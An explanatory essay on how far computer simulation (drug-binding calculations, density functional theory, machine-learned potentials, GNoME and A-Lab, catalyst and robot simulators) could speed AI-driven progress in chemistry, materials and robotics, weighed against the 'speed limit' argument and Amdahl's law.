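Strong binding doesn't guarantee that a drug will work. Zasocitinib's K_d for its target is 0.0038 nanomolar, but the concentration needed to halve one of the immune signals it is meant to block in human blood was 51 nanomolar, over 13,000 times as much. In blood, a drug also sticks to other proteins, has to get into cells, and may have to block most of its target before the signal weakens. The signal also has to matter to the disease, which no calculation of binding can establish.

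Toxicity is harder still to predict because harm can come from any of thousands of other proteins, or from substances the liver makes from the drug. FEP could in principle estimate binding to each protein with a known structure, but not whether that binding would injure anyone. Researchers instead tested zasocitinib in the laboratory against hundreds of related enzymes, and then in people.

Detecting rare side effects also requires many patients. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000, by the same calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. Even if all 320 patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug and none had the side effect, the limit would be about one in 107.

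A neural network might learn some of these effects from data, without equations for them. But while researchers have collected millions of binding measurements, far fewer drugs have gone through human trials. Many groups are therefore starting with "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell's gene activity will change in response to a drug or a genetic alteration.

Simple methods have been hard to beat even at this. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven neural networks, five of them large models pretrained on data from many cells. One task was to predict what happens when researchers increase the activity of two genes at once. The simple method combined the effects of changing each gene separately. If one change doubles the activity of a third gene and the other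 triples it, the method predicts a sixfold increase. It can't predict interactions between the two changes, yet all the neural networks had larger errors.

More data may help. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that its model State beat simple methods after training on data from more than 100 million cells that researchers had altered or treated with drugs. But most of these cells were grown in a dish, without a liver to break the drug down or an immune system to react to it.

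## Predicting new materials before making them

A new battery material doesn't need clinical trials, the slowest stage of drug development. But someone still has to make it, and finding one new stable crystal can take months of experiments, according to *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023). Computers can now assess millions of crystals by estimating how strongly the atoms hold together, which depends on the electrons.

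### Density functional theory

Quantum mechanics gives an equation for the energy of the electrons, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with their number. Electrons repel one another, so the solution depends on the positions of all of them at once. Ten electrons have 30 coordinates, so with only ten grid points per coordinate, a computer would have to store 10³⁰ numbers.

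Density functional theory, or DFT, works with the electron density instead, which is how much of the electrons' charge is at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same grid needs only 1,000 numbers. The theory divides the total energy into four parts:

E = T + E_nuclei + E_repulsion + E_xc

T is the energy of motion that the electrons would have if they didn't affect one another. The next two terms are the energy of the electrons' attraction to the atomic nuclei and of the ordinary electrical repulsion between electrons. E_xc, the exchange–correlation energy, covers all the remaining quantum effects. The program searches for the density with the lowest total energy. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a calculation for a crystal with twice as many electrons takes about eight times as long.

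This method would be exact if the formula for E_xc were known, but nobody knows it, so researchers choose from hundreds of approximations. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that these are still not accurate enough to predict experiments reliably, which requires errors within about 1 kcal/mol for chemical reactions. As a result, computer searches often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large share of them fail.

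The error is a bias, because repeating the calculation gives the same answer. For example, a popular approximation called PBE tends to make chemical bonds too weak, which makes the calculated crystals slightly too large. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, had to correct for this before comparing calculated crystals with X-ray measurements.

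### Machine-learned potentials

A machine-learned potential is a neural network trained on DFT results. It takes the positions and elements of the atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them, without calculating anything about the electrons. It is often thousands of times faster than DFT, and the advantage grows with the size of the system, because the network's computing time rises roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, more slowly than DFT's.

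This speed matters most for simulating motion. To find out whether lithium ions can move through a solid battery material, researchers must follow the atoms over many small time steps. With DFT, they can routinely follow only hundreds of atoms for hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), according to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023).

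However, the network learns DFT's errors along with the physics. Suppose DFT is wrong about a crystal's energy by 50 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, or about 1.2 kcal/mol, and the network matches DFT to within 11 meV per atom. Training on more DFT results can bring the network closer to DFT, but it can't reduce DFT's own 50 meV error.

### Stability depends on the competition

A crystal can have strongly bound atoms and still be unstable if the same atoms would have a lower energy in some other combination of compounds. Predicting stability therefore means comparing the crystal's energy with that of everything else its atoms could form.

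If we set the energy of two pure elements, A and B, to zero, a known compound AB might have an energy of −600 meV per atom. If a proposed compound, A₃B, broke down into AB and pure A, half its atoms would end up in AB, so the average energy would be −300 meV per atom. A₃B is stable only if its energy is below that. At −320 meV per atom it would be stable by 20 meV per atom, and at −280 it would tend to break down, even though both energies are lower than that of the pure elements. Researchers call the boundary set by the lowest-energy combinations the convex hull.

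An error in any competitor's calculated energy can therefore make the prediction wrong. If the true energy of AB is −660 meV, the limit for A₃B moves to −330, and a compound correctly calculated at −320 is unstable. Errors partly cancel when the competitors are chemically similar, but less so when one is a gas. The comparison also includes only compounds that somebody has thought of, so a later discovery can show that a crystal predicted to be stable is not.

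### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

In 2023, Google DeepMind used this approach in a system called GNoME. Merchant and colleagues swapped elements in known crystals to produce more than a billion candidates over the whole project. A neural network predicted each candidate's energy, and DFT then checked the most promising ones. The researchers added the DFT results to the network's training data for the next round. The share of the network's selected structures that proved stable in DFT rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% after six rounds.

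The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Only 381,000 of them remained stable when the comparison also included the other new crystals. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 crystals that were stable by the same calculation.

GNoME needed no new experiments, so "stable" here means stable according to DFT. As with drug candidates, choosing the best predictions favours those whose errors make them look better than they are. Merchant and colleagues checked for this by using a more accurate approximation, under which 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements were still stable, compared with 90% for an older database. They also found that other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are correct, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had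 tried to make most of the others and failed attempts rarely get into databases.

The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" that any of the crystals were at once new, believable and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found a known compound with a closely related structure for every one. About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes them impractical for most uses. One proposed fluoride contains whole molecules of fluorine gas, possibly because DFT has difficulty comparing solids with gases.

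Their most serious objection is that GNoME predicts ordered structures for some materials that would probably be disordered. In one of its compounds, TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate, regular positions. The two elements are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly share those positions at random, making the compound an ordinary mixture with a known structure. DFT doesn't account for this because it describes the crystal at absolute zero, where randomness has no advantage. In a furnace, random mixing lowers the free energy by kT·ln 2 for each position that either element can occupy with equal probability. At 1,000 kelvin, this is about 60 meV per position, or 24 meV per atom of TbSmSeO₂, which can easily outweigh a small energy advantage from keeping the elements apart.

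A variation on a known crystal can still be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves note that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring already-known compounds. But someone has to find out what the compound does before it can be put to use. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 GNoME crystals that might conduct lithium ions well, but their conductivity was also a prediction.

### A-Lab and its correction

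Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab to test such predictions quickly. Robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and record its X-ray scattering pattern, which depends on the crystal's structure. Software trained on published recipes chooses the starting powders and the temperature. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, another algorithm suggests a new recipe.

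In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as novel. They had chosen targets that DFT predicted to be stable or within 10 meV per atom of stability, and for which A-Lab's software had no recipe.

Four months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They went through the X-ray data by hand and found that many of the software's fits were poor. For two thirds of the compounds A-Lab had classed as successes, they found no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. Five of the products were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. X-rays can barely distinguish elements with similar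 numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, so some of these compounds would produce almost the same pattern whether or not the atoms were ordered.

Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in 2026. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 compounds and judged four inconclusive. They removed another compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57, or 63%.

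In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty but not that A-Lab failed to make its targets, because they count a disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a compound with a given composition, but it is a weaker test of DFT, which had predicted a particular ordered structure.

### Why stable compounds can be hard to make

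The 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make show what the calculations left out. In 11 cases, the reactions were too slow because some step released too little energy to drive the reaction. In one case an ingredient evaporated, and in another the product melted and formed a glass. DFT had already predicted that one target would be slightly unstable. Only three failures seemed to come from errors in the calculated energies.

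One of those three was La₅Mn₅O₁₆. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV per atom above the convex hull. DFT had therefore underestimated the stability of a competing compound, as in the AB example.

Better energies for the finished crystals would not have been enough to prevent the other failures. The researchers made two of the slow-forming compounds by regrinding the powders and heating them to a higher temperature. The choice of ingredients also mattered, since only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. The first recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed intermediate compounds that released only 8 meV per atom in the final step. A different set of ingredients formed an intermediate that released 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

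Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between the calculated stability of their 57 targets and success in making them. Nearly all the targets were predicted to be stable, so the calculation may still be useful for rejecting bad candidates. But among compounds predicted to be stable, greater calculated stability doesn't seem to make a compound easier to produce.

### Catalysts in the computer and in the cell

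A material must also perform well in its intended use. The most direct comparison of calculated and measured performance is *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)*, by Abed, Kim and colleagues (2024), a project led by Meta and the University of Toronto. It covered catalysts for two reactions that run on electricity, one that produces hydrogen from water and one that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, ethylene and other useful chemicals.

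The team made 572 samples from combinations of 13 elements and tested 441 electrodes, including repeats. Merging near-identical samples left 179 distinct results. The team also calculated how strongly six molecules and fragments, such as hydrogen and carbon monoxide, stick to the surfaces of 19,406 materials. They used a machine-learned potential to adjust the atoms' positions in 685 million trial arrangements and checked the most promising with about 20 million DFT calculations.

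They then trained simple statistical models to predict the laboratory results from these calculations and from basic properties of the elements. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for:

| Measured result | One sample held back | Every sample with the same elements held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen reaction: voltage | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Carbon dioxide reaction: hydrogen produced | 0.46 | 0.22 |
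| Carbon dioxide reaction: carbon monoxide produced | 0.44 | 0 |
| Carbon dioxide reaction: liquids produced | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Carbon dioxide reaction: ethylene produced | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The last column matters most for discovery, because a new catalyst is likely to be a combination of elements that nobody has tested. In that column, the predictions worked fairly well for hydrogen but hardly at all for carbon dioxide.

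Even for hydrogen, the calculations added little within this test. A model that used only properties of the elements, such as size and mass, reached an R² of 0.53. The two models differed more when the team applied them to all 19,406 materials. Platinum is among the best catalysts for this reaction, and the model based on DFT ranked it near the top even though no sample had contained any. The other model ranked about half of the materials above platinum. A single result that was already known is limited evidence, but it suggests that physics helps most with materials unlike those already tested.

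The hydrogen reaction has one product and depends largely on how strongly hydrogen sticks to the surface. If it sticks too weakly, the reaction doesn't start, and if it sticks too strongly, the hydrogen doesn't leave. Carbon dioxide can turn into many products through a network of steps, and small changes in the surroundings can favour one product over another.

The simulation left out most of those surroundings. It placed one molecule at a time on a clean, perfect surface, whereas a working catalyst touches liquid, gas and dissolved salts and is exposed to an electric field. Abed and colleagues list acidity, temperature and reactor design among the other missing influences.

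The simulated crystal also often differed from the real sample. Only 43 of the 179 results came from samples that closely matched a single known structure. The other samples contained several structures or none that the researchers could identify, so they simulated the nearest available crystal. They also didn't know which surfaces the real particles exposed. When they gave more weight to the surfaces that theory predicts on a particle of ideal shape, R² for hydrogen fell from 0.59 to 0.41.

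Abed and colleagues project that 10,000 to 100,000 samples would greatly improve the hydrogen predictions. The hydrogen test takes nine minutes, so a single test cell could test 10,000 samples in about two months. But making that many would take one machine more than three years, at three hours per sample. A nine-minute test also can't show whether a catalyst will last, which matters a great deal in industry.

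### A learned correction to DFT

Luise and colleagues at Microsoft tried to reduce the bias at its source by training a neural network, Skala, to supply the unknown exchange–correlation term. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from slower, more exact quantum calculations, so the extra accuracy came from more computing rather than new experiments. On a standard benchmark of molecules, Skala had a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of leading approximations that need considerably more computation.

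Skala's training data contained molecules and single atoms but no solid crystals. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on solids without retraining. For 13 forms of ice, it matched a more exact method to within about 0.3 kcal/mol on average. But ice consists of separate water molecules, which resemble the training data. In a set of other solids, Skala consistently put the atoms too close together, the opposite of PBE's error. A learned term will therefore probably need training data from solids to work well for the oxides and metals in GNoME's database.

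### Superconductors found in 2026

Potentials and related networks have grown much larger. ElementsClaw, an AI agent from Chinese universities and Alibaba's research academy, searches for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. It uses a billion-parameter network trained on a database of 125 million molecules and crystals. According to 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours on one graphics processor and predicted that 68,000 of them would superconduct. The main experimental database, built up over decades, lists about 2,000 superconductors.

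The researchers made four of the candidates, and all four superconducted. One of them, HfZrRe₄, had a structure that the AI generated from scratch. This is stronger evidence than a DFT check because the researchers observed superconductivity in the laboratory. However, we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many candidates they tried. All four also contain rhenium together with zirconium, hafnium or both, so they are weak evidence about the other candidates. If the network wrongly selected just 1% of the materials that don't superconduct, about 24,000 of its 68,000 predictions would be false.

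The new superconductors aren't yet useful, since the best of them works only below 6.5 kelvin, or about −267°C. Their novelty is also in question. Cheetham and Seshadri consider hafnium and zirconium so similar that the two would almost certainly mix at random in a crystal. HfZrRe₄ would then be an even blend of two simpler compounds, HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂.

### Laboratories built for feedback

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote the GNoME and A-Lab papers, later co-founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. The company is building automated laboratories so that AI models can learn from experiments. The title of 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) gives Fedus's view that AI should move into the laboratory now that it has succeeded in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof, but confirming that a powder reacts as predicted takes a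 physical experiment.

Such feedback improved A-Lab's yield for nine targets, including six that its first recipes had failed to produce at all. The lab's algorithm recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had formed, then avoided recipes that would form the same products without reaching the target. This could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target.

A-Lab attempted 57 compounds in 17 days, and at that rate it would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's. Laboratories are still too slow to test every candidate, so researchers need simulation to help choose which materials to make, and that choice depends on how a material can be made as well as its crystal structure. Discovered Materials, a company looking for insulators that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips, tested seven general AI models, since superseded, on this task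 in its *Material Discovery Bench*. All seven found new materials that were stable in calculations, averaging between 1.3 and 4 per run. Only one material, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to produce the candidates in its own laboratory.

*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. They still need people to refill powders and fix faults, but the dispute over A-Lab points to a more serious problem for any company that wants to train models on their results. If the software misidentifies a product, the error enters the training data as if it were a measurement, and repeating the experiment with the same software won't remove it.

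## How much simulation could speed up AI's progress in the physical world

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt within seconds and a model can learn from millions of attempts. Chemists, drug developers and robot makers wait much longer for results. Some researchers conclude that slow feedback will limit AI's progress in the physical world, however capable the models become. Simulation could weaken this limit, depending on how much of the waiting it removes.

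### Small gaps in Go, code and proofs

The journalist Timothy Lee attributes AI's uneven progress to the sim-to-real gap. The rules of Go are the same in training as in a match, so DeepMind's AlphaZero could become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. A Python program also follows the same precise rules in training and in real use. For mathematics, developers use Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes.

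Most other work involves people and objects that nobody can simulate as well. Lee therefore doesn't expect AI to massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, and doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, similarly contrasts a programming tool, which returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, with ordering a protein from a laboratory, which takes far longer.

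Lee writes that we don't know how to simulate a rope, a half-full glass of wine or a balloon well enough to train a robot. That seems too strong for rope, because policies have learned to thread one through clips using Wang, Syed and colleagues' video models. But those models first needed hours of real recordings. The sim-to-real gap depends on both the object and how much real data goes into the simulator.

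### The speed-limit argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages limits how fast the transformation can happen.

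One limit is the need to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes a comparison of AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produced better data for the next version. AlphaZero took hours, while the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving.

Simulation could loosen this limit without removing it. Suppose a company needs to increase its testing from 10,000 miles a year to 100 million. If it can safely triple the distance each year, that will take more than eight years. If simulated tests justified a tenfold increase each year, it would take four.

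Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow AI developers to quickly scale up experiments on people. Tests outside real use may not be enough. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that their forecast doesn't require AI capabilities to stop improving. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

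In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked whether skills learned in games, code and simulations might transfer to messier tasks. Narayanan agreed that such transfer, or "truly convincing simulations", would be evidence against a speed limit. He added that the consequences of errors matter too. An AI-written research report can be useful despite some mistakes, but an AI that shops for its user can waste money.

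There has since been some transfer to robots. In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* noted that robotics had gained little directly from the leading general models, because robotics companies mostly trained their own models on their own data. By November, general models held the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot controllers. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best controller completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months, after rising from 17% to 25% over the previous year. This is faster than the speed-limit argument suggests, but the models may have trained on robot data, so it isn't clear how much of their skill came from other sources.

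Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position that same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. So feedback can be a problem even for work done entirely on a computer, if the work can't be scored automatically.

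For medicine, they start from slow clinical trials and ask how to make drug testing faster and what prevents testing drugs in simulation. This leaves more room for simulation than assuming a fixed limit on how fast trials can go.

### Amodei and the industrial explosion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an influential case for faster progress in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that progress depends on more than intelligence. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he points out that more pilots don't help an air force much if it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of the essay, lists five limits: experiments take time, some data doesn't exist yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people can resist or have to stay involved, and physical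 laws can't be broken.

Even so, Amodei thinks AI could make important biological discoveries at least ten times as fast. According to quotations collected by AI for Less Suffering, this would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including designing and directing experiments. It could also develop cell and animal models, or simulations, that better predict what a drug will do in people, so fewer trials would have to be repeated. But Amodei accepts that a major project may have a minimum duration, because cells and animals develop at their own speed and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.

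A commenter in a discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks this is too cautious because it is hard to rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't show which delays will end.

Another way to get more feedback is to build many more machines. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human labour, and eventually factories make products with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill make a case for the physical economy doubling every week, and consider how natural resources would limit this growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* arrives at a slower rate. It uses US government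 data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, instead of every few decades.

Ten times as many robots could run ten times as many experiments at once, but a test that has to last a year would still take a year. Growth also starts from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, 30 times current output. Simulation may therefore be most valuable while robots are still scarce.

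### How much faster the whole project goes

Suppose simulation makes a share p of the work s times faster. If the project originally took 1 unit of time, the part that simulation doesn't affect still takes 1 − p, and the rest takes p/s. Therefore

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, if a drug takes 12 years to develop and simulation makes 2 of those years instantaneous, p is 1/6 and p/s is zero. The project still takes 10 years, so it goes only 1.2 times faster.

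| Share of the work that simulation speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making a simulator faster soon brings little further benefit. If it affects half the work, going from 100 times faster to instantaneous improves the overall speed by only 1%. Making the simulator accurate enough to replace some of the remaining physical work is more useful. Suppose the 10 years left in the drug project consist of five two-year experiments in sequence. If better predictions make two of them unnecessary, the project takes 6 years, for an overall speed-up of 2.

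For a single 12-year project to go ten times faster, everything outside simulation would have to fit into 1.2 years. Amodei's tenfold figure is easier to reach because it is for the rate of discovery across a whole field. A field that runs ten times as many projects at once can make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project takes as long as before. But it would need enough laboratories and patients, and the first additional results would still take as long as usual to arrive. Running projects in parallel also helps less when one discovery depends on another.

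### Fewer failures and more data

The formula assumes that the project succeeds at the first attempt. If each attempt has a probability q of succeeding, a success takes 1/q attempts on average. With a 10% success rate and 12 years per attempt, each success takes an average of 120 years of project time, although many of the projects can run in parallel. Cutting two years from each attempt reduces the total to 100 years. Doubling the success rate instead reduces it to 60, and doing both reduces it to 50.

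This exaggerates the benefit because many projects fail before they have used all 12 years. But it shows that a simulator can save more time by preventing failures than by speeding up design. To do that, it has to predict the kinds of failure that actually occur. Better energy calculations would have prevented few of A-Lab's failures, and better binding calculations won't reveal most kinds of toxicity.

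Another reply to the speed-limit argument is that machines already in use supply data for calibrating simulators. For example, a delivery robot that slips on a wet ramp gives engineers a friction measurement they can use to train every later robot. Such data accumulates faster as the fleet grows. At Epoch AI's three-year doubling time, a tenfold increase takes about ten years, so a simulator that cut the need for real data by a factor of ten would be worth about a decade of growth.

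But somebody has to deploy the machines first. Lee notes that a company can release a robot that doesn't work well yet and let it improve by trial and error, but that this is much slower and more expensive than training in simulation. Releasing a robot early is also easier to justify if it sorts parcels than if it lifts patients. Simulation and deployment can reinforce each other, because a robot that has practised in simulation may be safe enough to use sooner.

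### Simulators built by AI

AI is already good at programming, and a simulator is a program. If AI could write accurate simulators of almost anything, it could turn many physical problems into the kind of problem it has improved at fastest.

Writing a simulator from scratch is still difficult for AI agents. *WorldSolver* (2026) asked them to write programs that simulate physical events, then checked whether each program ran and whether the result looked right and obeyed physics. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did best, with overall scores of 48.7% and 46.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now. Many agents failed to produce a program that ran, an error that fast feedback should help them fix.

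Adapting an existing simulator is easier. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) gives people and coding agents access to a simulator's physical models and contact settings, which they adjust until simulated objects behave like the real ones. It also uses force measurements, which can reveal errors that don't show up in video. *Agentic Real2Sim* (2026) uses agents that interpret images and text to build physics-based simulations of real scenes. GPT-6 Astra has done similar work, reconstructing a scene from recordings of a robot.

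In *SimEX*, a 2026 system from Amazon's robotics researchers, a coding agent tries out procedures in a roughly correct simulator before using them on the robot. The simulation doesn't need to match reality closely, because the agent can revise what it has learned after a few real attempts. The agent learned to fold towels, scan barcodes and handle plates without demonstrations and with only 10 minutes of practice on the real robot.

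This is strong evidence that AI can reduce the real practice needed for some tasks. It is weaker evidence that AI can make simulators accurate, since *SimEX* was designed to work without an accurate one. An agent can check in seconds whether its simulator runs, but to check whether a simulated towel folds like a real one, it has to compare the two. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* similarly argues that a computer can test whether an automated researcher has improved, but testing a better algorithm for robots requires real-world experiments.

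In some cases, a slower and more exact calculation can replace physical experiments. Microsoft trained Skala, its learned correction to density functional theory, on such calculations. AI could improve simulators of molecules this way with little new laboratory data. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a kitchen full of objects or a patient's immune system.

### Where the two sides disagree

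How much simulation could speed up progress depends largely on how quickly the need for real data grows as tasks get harder. The pendulum needed about ten measurement rollouts and the walking robot's motor model less than four minutes of recordings, but these systems had few unknowns. Suppose a task depends on five physical properties, each with four possible values. If engineers can study the properties separately, testing every value takes 20 trials. If every combination behaves differently, they need 4⁵, or 1,024 trials. Physical equations can reduce that number by predicting how the properties combine, so engineers don't have to test each combination. Optimists about simulation expect equations to do this for most hard tasks, while sceptics expect more of those tasks to involve interactions that the equations leave out.

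Confirming that a machine is more reliable also takes more real tests. By the same calculation as for road deaths, engineers need about 300 real attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for less than 0.1%. *SimEX*'s ten minutes of practice may be enough to learn a task but is far too little to confirm failure rates this low.

The two sides also differ over whether one simulator can be used for many tasks. One magnetic simulator worked for every plasma shape at the TCV tokamak, whereas Wang, Syed and colleagues built a separate video model for each robot task. If a simulator takes 1,000 hours of work and real recordings to build, that is 10 hours per task if it is used for a hundred tasks, but 1,000 if it is used for only one. AI agents could make reuse less important by reducing the work, but each new simulator might still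 need its own recordings. A traffic simulator can also go out of date as people get used to driverless cars.

Finally, there is disagreement about whether the required physical tests can become shorter. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so it takes a lot of evidence to show that they work at all. The statistics support him. A trial with two equal groups typically needs about

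16/d² patients per group

where d is the drug's benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of evidence. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. If simulation leads to much better drugs, trials could therefore recruit fewer patients and finish sooner.

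A small trial can miss rare side effects, and a harm that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial, however strong the drug is. Before letting a simulator replace a long trial, regulators would need evidence that it can predict such harms. They could ask companies to submit simulated predictions before each trial starts and compare them with the results, but the first comparisons would have to wait until those trials ended.
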